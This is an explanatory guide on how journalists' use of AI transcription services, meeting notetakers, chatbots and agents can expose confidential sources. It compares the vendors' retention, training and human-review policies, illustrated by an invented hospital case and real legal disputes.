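# Protecting confidential sources when newsrooms use AI assistants

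## What does a promise of confidentiality cover, and where do AI tools touch it?

A confidential source gives a journalist information or documents on the promise that the journalist will not reveal who they are. Source protection is the practice of keeping that identity secret. The source may be a nurse reporting unsafe wards or an official describing a secret policy, and may lose their job or go to prison if identified. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (1996) that protecting sources is one of the basic conditions for press freedom. Newsrooms also write the duty into their own rules. Guardian News & Media's *Editorial Code of Practice Guidelines* (2026), for example, have a section on source care and protection.

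Reporters could once keep a promise of confidentiality largely by staying silent and locking up their notebooks. Now they also pass source material (recordings, transcripts, notes, documents and messages that could identify a confidential source) through AI software, most of it run by outside companies. Each company that receives the material may hold a copy that someone else can demand, steal or search.

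### What the journalist promises

A promise of confidentiality covers the source's identity. The journalist may publish the information, which is usually why the source came forward, but must not let it lead back to the person. This requires more than leaving out the name. When the Council of Europe (2000) recommended that its member states protect journalists' sources, it defined "information identifying a source" to include four categories: the source's name, personal data, voice and image; the circumstances in which the journalist got the information; the unpublished content of what the source provided; and personal data generated by the journalist's own work. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum to Recommendation No. R (00) 7* (2000) gives examples such as the time and place of a meeting, lists of telephone calls, records of computer communications, travel arrangements and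 bank statements. Details beyond the name are covered if they are likely to lead to the person. The European Parliament's more recent *European Media Freedom Act* similarly bars EU states, subject to exceptions, from forcing media organisations to disclose information "capable of identifying" their sources.

In an invented case, a hospital employee gives a reporter a 60-minute recorded interview and a 40-page internal file. The hospital has 3,000 staff, and its document system shows that 45 of them opened the file. In the interview the employee mentions working nights, which fits nine of the 45. The employee also describes a meeting that four of the nine attended, and only one of those four was off duty when the recording began. No single detail identifies the employee, but together they leave only one person. Someone with only the published story may be unable to narrow the list below 45,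 or below nine. The transcript reveals the meeting, and the recording's metadata (data about a file, such as its time, title, account or device, rather than its content) shows when the recording began.

Michael Lista, a Canadian investigative reporter, thinks that handing a recording to a software company already breaks the promise of confidentiality. In the Review of Journalism's *Who’s Listening?*, an article from about 2020, he said that sources tell their story under an unspoken contract that they will be fairly represented and protected, and that reporters abandon this contract when they voluntarily give third-party companies access. He records on an old Sony device that cannot connect to the internet. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told the magazine she would never speak to a reporter if she thought her words were going to a transcription service. Sam Liang,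 chief executive of the transcription company Otter.ai, replied that journalists already depend on outside companies such as Zoom and Dropbox, though he conceded that users have to trust a company to follow its own policies. Paul Adams, who teaches journalism at Carleton University, would worry much more about an interview with a whistleblower than one with a prime minister.

Adams's distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help the hospital employee, who is the sort of person he would worry about. The Council of Europe's text extends protection to other people who learn a source's identity through collecting, editing or distributing news, and its examples are secretaries, colleagues, printers, editors and employers. A vendor, meaning a company that supplies an AI or transcription tool, doesn't clearly belong to that group, so the text doesn't settle the matter either.

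### Who wants the identity, and what they can do

The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US group that trains journalists in digital security, tells reporters to begin a story by asking what they are protecting, from whom, what that adversary can do, how likely it is, and what they can do about it. The answers vary considerably by adversary.

An employer has an advantage in identifying a source because it owns the systems the source used. The hospital can look up who opened, printed or emailed the file and compare that list with shift rosters and door records. It generally doesn't need a court order to search its own logs.

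A litigant can seek evidence through a court during discovery (called disclosure in English courts), when each side can demand it from the other and sometimes from third parties. In *Noel Anthony Clarke v Guardian News & Media Ltd*, Mrs Justice Steyn recorded that the claimant applied in February 2025 for a disclosure order against the publisher he was suing.

Leak investigators can use search warrants and subpoenas, which are legal demands for records or testimony. When FBI agents searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson, they took two laptops, a phone and a voice recorder. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal support, noted that the devices could identify sources with no connection to the case, and that investigators had reportedly told Natanson she was not their target. Agents may also go to the companies that hold a reporter's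 accounts. In the earlier prosecution of James Wolfe, a former Senate aide, investigators already had his encrypted messages but still compelled the production of many years of records from reporter Ali Watkins's phone and Google account, according to the Reporters Committee's *Everything we know about the Trump Administration's first records seizure*.

Foreign states can hack or plant spyware, and they can use their own laws against companies on their territory. Lista was interviewing asylum-seekers who had crossed into Manitoba, including a gay man whom the United States had ordered back to Ghana. He feared that a recording in cloud storage would end up on a server in Silicon Valley, where an American subpoena could reach it.

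Criminals can use a stolen password to take over an account, then sell its contents or threaten to publish them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes many large hacks to employee accounts that lacked a second login step.

### How ordinary records point to a person

A recent US case shows this narrowing. On 23 October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor who provided services to the CIA, and charged him under the Espionage Act with passing national defence information to a journalist. No court has tried the case, and the government's account remains an allegation. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) quotes the CIA's director as saying that the arrest followed a referral from the agency, so the organisation whose reports had leaked started the case.

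The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) lists the evidence in the FBI's affidavit: database logs, phone records, building access records, emails, and edits that the contractor and the journalist exchanged in a shared Google document. Investigators matched five articles on the journalist's Substack newsletter to five classified reports. No more than six people had visited the newsletter from the government facility between March and October. Of those, investigators identified only Brinksman, the contractor, as having opened all five reports and viewed all five articles.

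*DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026) describes an alleged routine in which Brinksman would read a report, leave the secure area where phones were not allowed, fetch his phone from his car, call the journalist and go back in. The FBI counted more than 800 calls or attempted calls between the two in 2026, and noted that several pages of a notebook on Brinksman's desk had missing corners.

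The calls are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the government also says the two were a couple. *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release* (Poulson, 2026) reports that an FBI agent at the bail hearing could not say whether they called each other more on the days of the alleged leaks, or whether the articles drew on more than one source. Prosecutors acknowledged that they had found no hard-copy classified documents at his home. The six people in the group all read the newsletter at work, which a careful source would not do. Investigators said they had found no classified information in the article that came from the shared Google document, but the edits to the document still linked the two accounts.

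A judge released Brinksman before trial, and a second judge upheld the order. Gosztola (2026) reports in *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* that the first judge had pressed prosecutors for "fact-based" evidence to support their suggestion that Brinksman might sell secrets or take refuge in an embassy. The bail ruling did not test the charge itself.

The Tracker's account doesn't mention an AI chat log, the stored record of a user's prompts and uploads and the AI's replies. In the FBI's account, investigators narrowed six people down to one without such a log. A chat log would be another ordinary record of the same kind, but it can also contain the source's own words.

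### Five kinds of tool

Most journalists now use AI in some form. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, published in November 2025, found that 56% used AI professionally on a weekly basis, based on a broadly representative survey of 1,004 UK journalists conducted a year earlier. Cision, a public relations software company, found that the share of journalists using no AI tools fell from 33% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (2026). In Australia, Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* reports that 54% of 803 journalists used AI, up from 37% in 2024. The samples and questions differ, so the figures are better read as rough levels than as a trend.

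**Transcription services** turn speech into text. The reporter uploads an audio file, the vendor's servers process it, and a transcript appears in the reporter's account. The Reuters Institute found that 49% of UK journalists use AI for transcription or captioning at least monthly, more than for any other task. Press Gazette (2026) gives a 2026 figure of 41% for transcribing or summarising interviews and audio. Muck Rack, another public relations software company, found 40% using transcription tools, which Matter's *Examining Muck Rack’s “State of Journalism in 2026” Report* (2026) describes as steady.

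**Meeting notetakers** join a video call as an extra participant, or listen from one person's computer, and produce a transcript and summary afterwards. Anyone on the call can use one, so a copy of the conversation may be stored in an account the reporter doesn't know about. The Freedom of the Press Foundation advises having a plan for when a notetaker joins uninvited. The Reuters Institute asked about tasks, not products, so its 49% figure probably includes notetakers. There seems to be no good figure for journalists' use of notetakers alone.

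**Chatbots** answer typed questions and work on text or files the user adds, so a reporter can ask one to summarise a file or find every mention of a date. According to Muck Rack's 2026 figures, 47% of journalists use ChatGPT, 22% use Gemini and 12% use Claude.

**AI features built into email and documents** summarise a thread, suggest a reply or search a shared drive. The material is already there, so the reporter uploads nothing, and the feature may arrive with a software update that nobody in the newsroom asked for. Direct figures for journalists are lacking here too. The nearest come from a Digiday survey of 40 publishing professionals in late 2025, in which 53% (about 21 people) worked for companies using internal chatbots and AI assistants.

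**Agents** take actions as well as answering questions: they read email, open web pages, move files and send messages. The best available figure on their use comes from a Muck Rack survey of 500 communications professionals. The University of Minnesota's *Attitudes towards AI in public relations and the general public* (2026) reports that 12% of the respondents who used AI used agents. This is a weak guide to newsrooms today, because the respondents were not journalists and the figure dates from the start of 2026 or before.

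### The account matters as much as the tool

A reporter can use the same AI model through a consumer account, a business account or an application programming interface (API). Reporters sign up for consumer accounts personally, often for free, and accept the vendor's standard terms. The newsroom has no contract with the vendor and usually doesn't know what is in the account. A business account belongs to the newsroom, which agrees separate terms and appoints administrators. They may be able to set deletion rules, which gives the newsroom more control, but they may also be able to read or export what reporters typed, which gives more people access. An API lets one program send text to another and get an answer back. A newsroom developer might use one to build a search tool for leaked files. The developer decides what the tool logs, but the vendor may keep its own logs. How long vendors keep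 the data depends heavily on which contract applies.

The Muck Rack percentages show only which product journalists use, so a ChatGPT user among the 47% might be on any of the three. There are reasons to suspect that many journalists use personal accounts. The Reuters Institute found no significant difference in AI use between freelances and staff after controlling for age and gender, and a freelance often has no newsroom account. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks for which journalists said they used AI themselves, but only eighth among the tasks for which they saw AI used at their outlet. The researchers suggest that some people may not be comfortable telling colleagues they use it. If so, a newsroom trying to list its copies of a source's interview will miss some.

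Most of the material goes outside the newsroom. In the same survey, 57% of journalists said their main outlet used only third-party AI tools, and another 34% said it used both third-party and in-house tools. Even the 9% with only in-house tools may be sending text out, since an in-house tool can still call an outside model through an API. Journalists seem fairly relaxed about this. In the survey, 25% were extremely concerned about AI inadvertently exposing personal data, while 60% were extremely concerned about damage to public trust in journalism.

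### Every copy in the hospital case

Suppose the hospital reporter does nothing unusual. She records the interview on her phone and uploads it to a transcription service. She gives the transcript and the 40-page file to a chatbot, asks for a summary, and then asks about particular passages. She writes the story in an online document with AI features switched on and emails the draft and the file to her editor. The newsroom has connected an AI agent to its mailbox to sort messages and prepare replies.

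| Step | Copies and records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The employee obtains the file | The original; a log of who opened it; the employee's own copy | Hospital; employee |
| Reporter and employee arrange to meet | Messages and call records | Both of them; phone or messaging companies |
| Interview | 60-minute recording, with its time and device | Reporter; her phone's backup provider, if backup is on |
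| File changes hands | The reporter's copy of the 40 pages | Reporter; any service that carried it |
| Transcription | Uploaded audio; transcript; account record | Transcription vendor and any company it uses for storage or processing; reporter, if she downloads the transcript |
| Summary and search | Uploaded transcript and file; prompts; replies | Chatbot vendor and any company it uses; newsroom administrators too, on a business account |
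| Drafting | Draft; earlier versions; requests to the built-in AI | Document provider; newsroom |
| Email to the editor | Draft and file, in a sent folder and an inbox | Email provider; newsroom; both people's devices |
| Agent reads the mailbox | Passages it passed to its model; summaries; a log of its actions | Agent vendor; model vendor, if different; newsroom |
| Routine backup | Further copies of any of these | Newsroom; its storage providers |

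One company may fill several of these roles, in which case fewer companies hold the material but the number of copies is the same. If the reporter deletes the chat, the transcription vendor still has the audio, and if she deletes both, the email remains. The agent's row is the easiest to overlook because she never gave the agent anything. She emailed her editor, and the agent had access to the mailbox.

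If the reporter had used an offline recorder, as Lista does, typed out her own quotes and read the file herself, the transcription and chatbot rows would be gone. The agent row would remain if she still emailed the draft and the file to her editor, because the agent reads the mailbox. The first row would also remain, because the hospital logs who opened the file regardless of what the reporter does. In the October complaint, the FBI began narrowing its search with a log of that kind.

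## What happens to an interview uploaded to a transcription service?

When the hospital reporter uploads her 60-minute recording, the transcription company receives a complete copy. It includes the employee's voice, which a colleague might recognise, the remark about working nights, and the description of the meeting. What happens next varies by company and sometimes by subscription, but the main steps are similar.

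### From upload to deletion

Rev, an American company that sells machine and human transcription, says in its customer help page *Privacy And Security* that uploaded files travel over HTTPS. HTTPS encrypts the data, scrambling it so that only a holder of the right key can read it. Someone monitoring the reporter's wifi can see that she sent something to Rev but can't hear the interview. This protection, called encryption in transit, ends at Rev's server, which decrypts the file when it arrives.

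Rev stores the file in the United States on computers it rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon's storage system encrypts the file again when writing it to disk (encryption at rest) and decrypts it whenever Rev's software retrieves it.

A speech recognition model then turns the audio into text. The model can't work on encrypted audio, so Rev's software has to give it the decrypted version.

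Transcription services pass some of the work to subprocessors, other companies that store or process customers' data for them. Rev's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) lists nine. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google supply computing for all of Rev's services. CoreWeave rents out the specialised chips that run AI models, Speechmatics transcribes some languages other than English, and eClerx, in India, supplies freelancers. Recall.ai records meetings, Rammer picks out topics and sentiment, and Braintrust logs and evaluates the output of AI features. A single interview in English probably wouldn't reach all nine. The list shows which products each company supports, but not which companies received a particular file.

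People may open the file too. If the reporter orders human transcription, one of Rev's freelancers listens to the recording. Rev's support and engineering staff have what the company calls "limited visibility" into files when they help customers or fix faults. A Rev representative told the Freedom of the Press Foundation that the company decides case by case whether employees can access transcripts, and that "there isn't a strict set of circumstances".

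The finished transcript appears in the reporter's account beside the audio. Rev keeps both until the customer deletes them or arranges automatic deletion. Trint, a competitor based in London, keeps the original upload for only 30 days, but it keeps the transcript and a converted copy of the recording, which it needs for playback, until the user deletes the transcript.

The date when the last copy is deleted is harder to establish. Rev says on its help page that it keeps no copy of a file after the customer deletes it. Yet its *Data Processing Addendum* refers customers to its legal department for its policy on retaining backup files, which suggests that some copies may last longer. Rev's *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows backups to outlast the original data, although that policy covers what Rev collects about its customers, not the files it processes for them. A reporter who needs a firm date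 would have to ask for one in writing. Deleting a file also may not undo its use in building or improving a vendor's AI models. In its *AI Training Opt-Out*, Rev says it uses data "perpetually", including after a customer has left.

### Why encryption at rest doesn't keep the vendor out

Encryption at rest protects a file from someone who has the disk but not the key. Rev gives the example of a stolen storage drive, which a thief couldn't read. But the system decrypts the file every time Rev's software transcribes, plays or displays it, so an employee with the right permissions can open the unencrypted file, as can an attacker who takes over that employee's account or the reporter's.

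The vendor can retrieve the readable audio and hand it over, so a court or an investigator doesn't have to break the encryption. Rev says its legal and security teams review every demand and decide what the law requires the company to provide.

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants' devices have the keys. The company carrying the messages can't read them, so it can't hand over their contents. *How private are transcription apps?* (Nadel, 2022) reports that none of the five most popular transcription apps offered this in 2022. An ordinary online service could hardly do so, because its servers need the audio to turn it into text. Transcribing on the reporter's own device avoids the problem, because the audio never leaves that device.

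### How four popular services compare

The Freedom of the Press Foundation informally polled more than 50 journalists about their favourite transcription services, then compared the four they mentioned most: Descript, Otter.ai, Rev and Trint. Its staff researched the companies' practices and emailed them questions, so the comparison relies largely on what the companies say about themselves.

All four companies can open customers' audio and transcripts, but they differ in when they allow it. Trint promised to look only in unusual cases and with the customer's written consent. Descript listed exceptions that allow access, such as when a customer asks customer service for help. Otter said it asked for explicit permission before anyone reviewed a recording by hand, for example through a box that users tick when they rate a transcript.

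Rev is a special case because it uses human transcribers, more than 60,000 of them according to the Foundation. They can open a file only while they work on it, and Rev checks their identity and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. In a 2019 OneZero article that the Foundation quotes, a Rev transcriber recalled an interview in which a journalist used a prisoner's name throughout, then said that some parts would be off the record or anonymous. A non-disclosure agreement gives Rev grounds to act against a transcriber who talks, but it didn't stop this one from describing the interview to a reporter.

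The companies also approach training differently. Trint's *Data privacy and press freedoms* (2025), a marketing article, says that the company improves its models with outside data sets and doesn't train on customers' files. Descript asks new users whether it may use their projects to improve the app, and disables this sharing for Enterprise accounts. Otter trains on recordings and transcripts through an automated process. It told the Foundation that this data may contain sensitive and identifying information, but that it separates the data from account details such as names and emails. This protects the reporter better than the source, because if someone says the source's name during the interview, it stays in the recording.

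Rev's policy is unclear because its own pages differ. The Foundation reported that Rev trained on customers' data by default but let them opt out by email. Rev says in *Privacy And Security* that its speech models may learn from human transcription orders unless the customer has opted out. In *AI Training Opt-Out*, it describes training on customers' content generally and offers the opt-out only to Enterprise and Unlimited customers. A freelancer on a cheaper plan should probably assume that Rev may train on her files and that she can't opt out.

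The table combines the Foundation's findings with the vendors' own documents.

| Service | Other companies involved | Training on customers' files | Two-factor login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descript | Google and Amazon for storage; Google for speech recognition; Rev for human transcription; OpenAI for some features | User chooses at sign-up; off for Enterprise | Enterprise accounts only |
| Otter.ai | Amazon for storage; OpenAI and Anthropic for processing | Yes | All accounts |
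| Rev | Nine listed companies, plus freelance transcribers | Yes; only Enterprise and Unlimited customers can opt out | All accounts |
| Trint | Amazon for storage; MongoDB for its database; Filestack for uploads | No, according to Trint | Enterprise accounts only |

Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Without it, anyone with the reporter's password can download every transcript in the account. Descript and Trint customers without an Enterprise account can get similar protection by signing in through a Google account that has two-factor login turned on.

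Some of the Foundation's entries are now old. It relies on a privacy policy from September 2024 for Otter and one from June 2025 for Trint. Transcription services' use of outside companies can change considerably. When the Foundation published an earlier version in January 2022, Nadel reported that Otter's documents suggested it used outside companies only for storage. By September 2024, Otter was using OpenAI and Anthropic to help process audio, though it said neither would store users' data. Rev's current list of subprocessors includes CoreWeave and Braintrust, which the Foundation didn't mention. Descript now lists Anthropic and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various AI models. Descript names the team that uses each company, but not the data each company receives.

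Trint has also updated its terms. Its *Our Platform Privacy Policy* (2026) is dated 4 August 2026, more than a year after the version the Foundation read. The Foundation reported that MongoDB had access to metadata about transcripts, which Trint described as the media's type, size and duration. In its *Information Security FAQs*, however, Trint says it stores the transcriptions themselves, encrypted, in a MongoDB database. A newsroom should ask Trint which description is correct, since a file's duration reveals far less than its text.

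None of the services published a transparency report, a regular count of how often governments demand users' data and how often the company complies. Google, whose Pinpoint tool can transcribe audio, publishes them. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *We evaluated the data security of five transcription services for journalists* noted that Google had disclosed information in response to more than 80% of government requests. That figure covers Google's services generally, so it is weak evidence about transcripts. The institute also found that Otter and Rev promise to tell users about a government request unless officials forbid it. When it asked Otter who could see users' data, a representative replied only, "You have access to your own conversations."

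### Which recordings to upload

The Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends avoiding transcription services altogether for recordings that could put people at risk if they fell into the wrong hands. It is comfortable with uploading an interview that the journalist plans to publish in full, and its own staff use Otter for this kind of audio. It thinks a service might make sense for embargoed research, where a leak before publication would be harmful but not catastrophic.

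Before uploading a recording, a reporter can ask whether she has promised to keep it confidential and whether she would accept a stranger listening to it. She should also find out which other companies would receive it and how well she has secured her account. The promise of confidentiality is enough to rule out uploading the hospital interview.

The alternative, transcribing by hand, is slow. Martin Shelton, who trains journalists at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, remembers typing for three or four hours to transcribe one hour of audio, so the hospital interview would take about half a working day. He suggests transcribing only the relevant passages. The Foundation encourages reporters with sensitive recordings to push for help with the typing or a later deadline.

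Davis Erin Anderson, the Foundation's digital director, told RJI that reporters could split a recording and upload only the on-the-record part. This works well for an interview with a named official who goes off the record for five minutes. It wouldn't help the hospital employee, whose voice is in every part of the file.

When reporters do use a service, the Foundation suggests that they download the transcript and then consider deleting it from the vendor's site. Staff reporters should check with the newsroom's lawyers before deleting it, because the newsroom may be under a legal hold, a duty to preserve records because of actual or expected litigation.

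### A name in a recording's title

A vendor also receives the title a reporter gives a recording. In November 2021 Phelim Kine, a Politico journalist who had once reported from Beijing, interviewed Mustafa Aksu and stored the recording in Otter. Aksu is a Uyghur human rights activist in the United States. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. Aksu was a constant target of phishing messages designed to steal passwords. Otter then sent Kine a survey asking about the purpose of the recording titled "Mustafa Aksu". The survey included the recording's date and time, to the second.

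According to Nadel, an Otter representative denied that the survey was genuine and told Kine to delete it without responding. The company later admitted sending it, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, confirmed this after analysing Kine's exchanges with Otter. In January 2022 an Otter employee said that the engineering team had requested the survey, and that it quoted the recording's title to help Kine remember it. He said that Otter was not monitoring Kine's account or content and had discontinued the survey. In February a spokesman wrote that Otter would not share data with a foreign government or law enforcement agency unless a valid US subpoena compelled it to.

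Software can paste a title into a survey automatically, so the survey isn't evidence that anyone at Otter listened to the interview or that the Chinese government learned of it. But Kine had typed the title to label his own file, and Otter's engineers used it in a survey. A neutral title such as "Interview 12" would have kept Aksu's name out of the survey, but it wouldn't have removed the date and time. In the hospital case, the time of the recording identified the employee among the last four candidates.

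### Notetakers that join the call

A reporter who never uploads anything can still have their speech sent to a transcription service if someone else on a call uses a meeting notetaker. That person links a calendar to the service, and the software finds the meeting link in each invitation, joins at the start time and sends everyone's speech to the vendor. Depending on the user's settings, the vendor may then send the notes to everyone invited, including people who missed the call.

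*Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), a complaint in a US federal court, alleges that Otter gave the other people on a call little say in whether they were recorded. If the host had no Otter account, Otter's notetaker asked only the host for permission to record. If the host had linked Otter to Zoom or a similar platform, the notetaker could join without asking anyone. Advance notices to participants were off by default, and only the host could disable the notetaker during the meeting. The complaint says a rival, Read.ai, lets any participant stop the recording. These are one side's claims, though the complaint cites Otter's own help pages for many of them.

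A reporter can't always spot an AI notetaker by looking for an unfamiliar participant in the call. Granola, for example, captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, so nothing extra appears in the call. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Granola advertises this as a feature. Granola can post a message in the meeting chat or add a watermark to the video, but only, the suit alleges, if the user turns these notices on. A reporter therefore needs to ask at the start of a call whether anyone is using a notetaker.

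She should also ask the source what software is running on their end. If the hospital employee took the call on a work computer, with a notetaker running under the hospital's account, the hospital could obtain the transcript without an investigation.

### The class action against Otter

On 24 February 2025, Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, joined a Zoom call in which another participant used Otter's notetaker. He sued the company on 15 August 2025, alleging that it had recorded him without his consent and used his words to train its models. The suit describes the conversation as confidential, according to Michigan Public (2025). *Otter.ai Privacy Class Action* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court combined his case with three others that October.

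The combined complaint goes further than Brewer's, alleging that Otter takes screenshots of meetings and creates voiceprints, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). A voiceprint is a set of measurements that lets software recognise the same speaker in another recording. If Otter does create voiceprints, leaving a source's name out of one call might do little to protect them, because Otter's software could match the voice to a meeting where someone had used the name.

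The plaintiffs also object to how long Otter keeps conversations. Otter says in its *Data retention policy* that it stores personal information "for as long as necessary to fulfill the purposes" it has set out. Training is one of those purposes and has no natural end, so the plaintiffs read the policy as permission to keep conversations indefinitely. Otter also tells account holders to make sure they have permission from the other people they record, which makes the journalist, not Otter, responsible for getting a source's agreement.

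Otter argued that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs had not suffered a concrete injury. Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss the case on these grounds in August 2026. She found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from the recording, transcription and retention of their private conversations, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs could argue Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, rather than simply the host's service provider, because they plausibly alleged that it used conversations to develop its own products.

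The main claims, under federal wiretap law, California privacy law and an Illinois law on biometric data, can proceed. The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs had not adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. Otter denies wrongdoing, and the August ruling did not find it liable, because at this stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

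Bleicher and Landis report that a similar suit against Google over AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet failed at the same stage in July 2026 because the plaintiffs could not identify any personal information that the AI had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

A win for the Otter plaintiffs may do little for a source whose interview a reporter uploads. The plaintiffs' wiretap claims depend on Otter capturing speech during the call. If a reporter records the interview and uploads the finished file later, the source would probably have a weaker wiretap claim, even though the vendor would hold the same audio.

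## How long do AI companies keep journalists' chats and files, and who can see them?

The hospital reporter gives a chatbot the transcript and the 40-page file. The chatbot's vendor then holds both, along with her questions and the AI's answers. How long a vendor keeps this material, and in what form, depends on its retention terms, which vary by company and type of account. When a user deletes a chat, the vendor usually erases it within 30 days, but several kinds of copies can last longer.

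### Standard periods by type of account

The main terms for personal accounts are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's privacy answers for its Copilot chatbot. The terms for business accounts are on other pages, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's privacy hub for Workspace, its package of email and document tools. The table leaves out the exceptions.

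| Company | Consumer account | Business account | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Enterprise administrators choose; up to 30 days after deletion | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days; some features store data for longer |
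| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Administrators choose: up to 36 months in the Gemini app, 90 days to no limit in Gmail and Docs | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days; cached data for up to 24 hours; some features store data for longer |
| Microsoft | 18 months by default | The newsroom's own retention policy | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring (2025 figure) |

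ChatGPT and Claude chats on a personal account don't expire, so a reporter who never deletes anything may still have an interview from 2024 in her history. The last figure in the table is the least certain because it comes from an answer Singh gave a customer on Microsoft's behalf (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, 2025), and Microsoft has since revised its data policy.

A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, but the AI company still stores it temporarily. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons, about as long as it takes to erase an ordinary chat that the user deletes immediately. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours. If a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and OpenAI may save its files too.

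Deleting a ChatGPT chat may not delete the files uploaded to it, because ChatGPT can save a separate copy in an area called Library (Space on some accounts). Files in a ChatGPT project also stay until someone deletes the file or the project, unless a workspace policy removes them first. If a reporter has connected ChatGPT to another app, such as her email, any data it used from that app stays with the chat. OpenAI says that disconnecting the app stops future access but doesn't remove data ChatGPT has already used.

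Some chatbots also store details about the user. Copilot's personalisation feature, on by default where Microsoft offers it, remembers details such as the user's name, interests and goals. Microsoft says the feature is designed to avoid sensitive subjects such as health, but it might not treat a reporter's interest in one hospital's night shifts as sensitive. Turning the feature off makes Copilot forget these details but does not delete the chats.

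### Copies that the newsroom or the hospital can search

On a business account, a deleted chat may remain in the newsroom's own records. Google lets administrators stop users from deleting their conversations with Gemini in Gmail and Docs. OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory lists a minimum retention period of 90 days for a workspace.

When someone uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Copilot, Microsoft copies their prompts and its responses into a hidden folder in their mailbox. The folder isn't meant for users or administrators to open, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which find evidence in an organisation's records. When a user deletes a chat, the messages move to a second hidden folder, where compliance staff can still search them.

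Suppose the newsroom keeps prompts for 30 days and a reporter deletes one on day 10. Someone with the right permissions could still find it for another 20 days, and usually for a few days after that while the system finishes deleting it. A legal hold on the mailbox delays the final deletion until the hold ends. If the reporter leaves the newsroom, the messages can stay in an inactive mailbox. The feature's memories can also be collected. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) lists them among the data that Copilot generates and explains how to collect that data.

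An organisation can also set Microsoft's compliance software to capture what its staff type into other companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. If a reporter uses a personal chatbot account at work, her employer may therefore have a copy of what she typed.

The hospital could use the same tools. If the employee had asked Copilot at work to summarise the 40-page file before leaking it, the hospital could search for that prompt without asking Microsoft or the newsroom for anything.

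### When people read the chats

AI companies use software to look for chats that may break their rules. If Anthropic's software flags a chat, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the scores the software gave it for up to seven, on both business and personal accounts. Journalists may be more likely than most users to have a chat flagged by mistake, because reporting on extremism, weapons or hacking involves the kind of text the software looks for.

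Google also has people read some consumer Gemini chats to improve its services. It disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, then keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. As with Otter's training data, removing the account details doesn't hide the source, because the hospital transcript would still mention the night shifts and the meeting.

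Google tells users, "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Users can turn off the Keep Activity setting to prevent future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement, but Google may still have people read those chats for safety reasons.

Microsoft doesn't let consumer Copilot users opt out of human review. Outside research organisations that work with Microsoft can also examine conversation logs, for example to learn how people search for extremist content. A reporter investigating an extremist group might type similar queries.

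Sending feedback on an answer can give the company another copy of the chat. When a Claude user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. Gemini users who have turned off Keep Activity can lose much of the benefit if they send feedback, because Google then collects up to 24 hours of their chats, including uploads, and may keep them for three years. On Workspace accounts, the feedback can include the prompt and the documents used to produce the answer unless the user unticks a box, and Google may keep the feedback for up to 18 months.

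The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company scans images and files that API customers upload and keeps any suspect image for a person to check. The scan could conceivably flag clinical photographs of children in a leaked hospital file by mistake, and a reviewer would then see part of the leak.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention is a contract term under which a vendor doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering, except in stated cases. It is mainly for organisations that use an API, and OpenAI has to approve each customer. A freelance journalist with a personal ChatGPT subscription can't get it by changing a setting.

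Even with approval, a newsroom has to choose features carefully, because OpenAI lists only some parts of its API as qualifying. Ordinary question-and-answer requests qualify, but stored files, saved conversations and vector stores (indexes that let software search documents by meaning) don't. If a newsroom developer builds a search tool by uploading the leaked hospital file to OpenAI's file storage, the file stays there until someone deletes it, regardless of the contract's terms on prompts. The developer could instead keep the file on the newsroom's server and send only the relevant passages with each question. OpenAI lists no retention at all for its audio transcription API, even for customers without the special terms.

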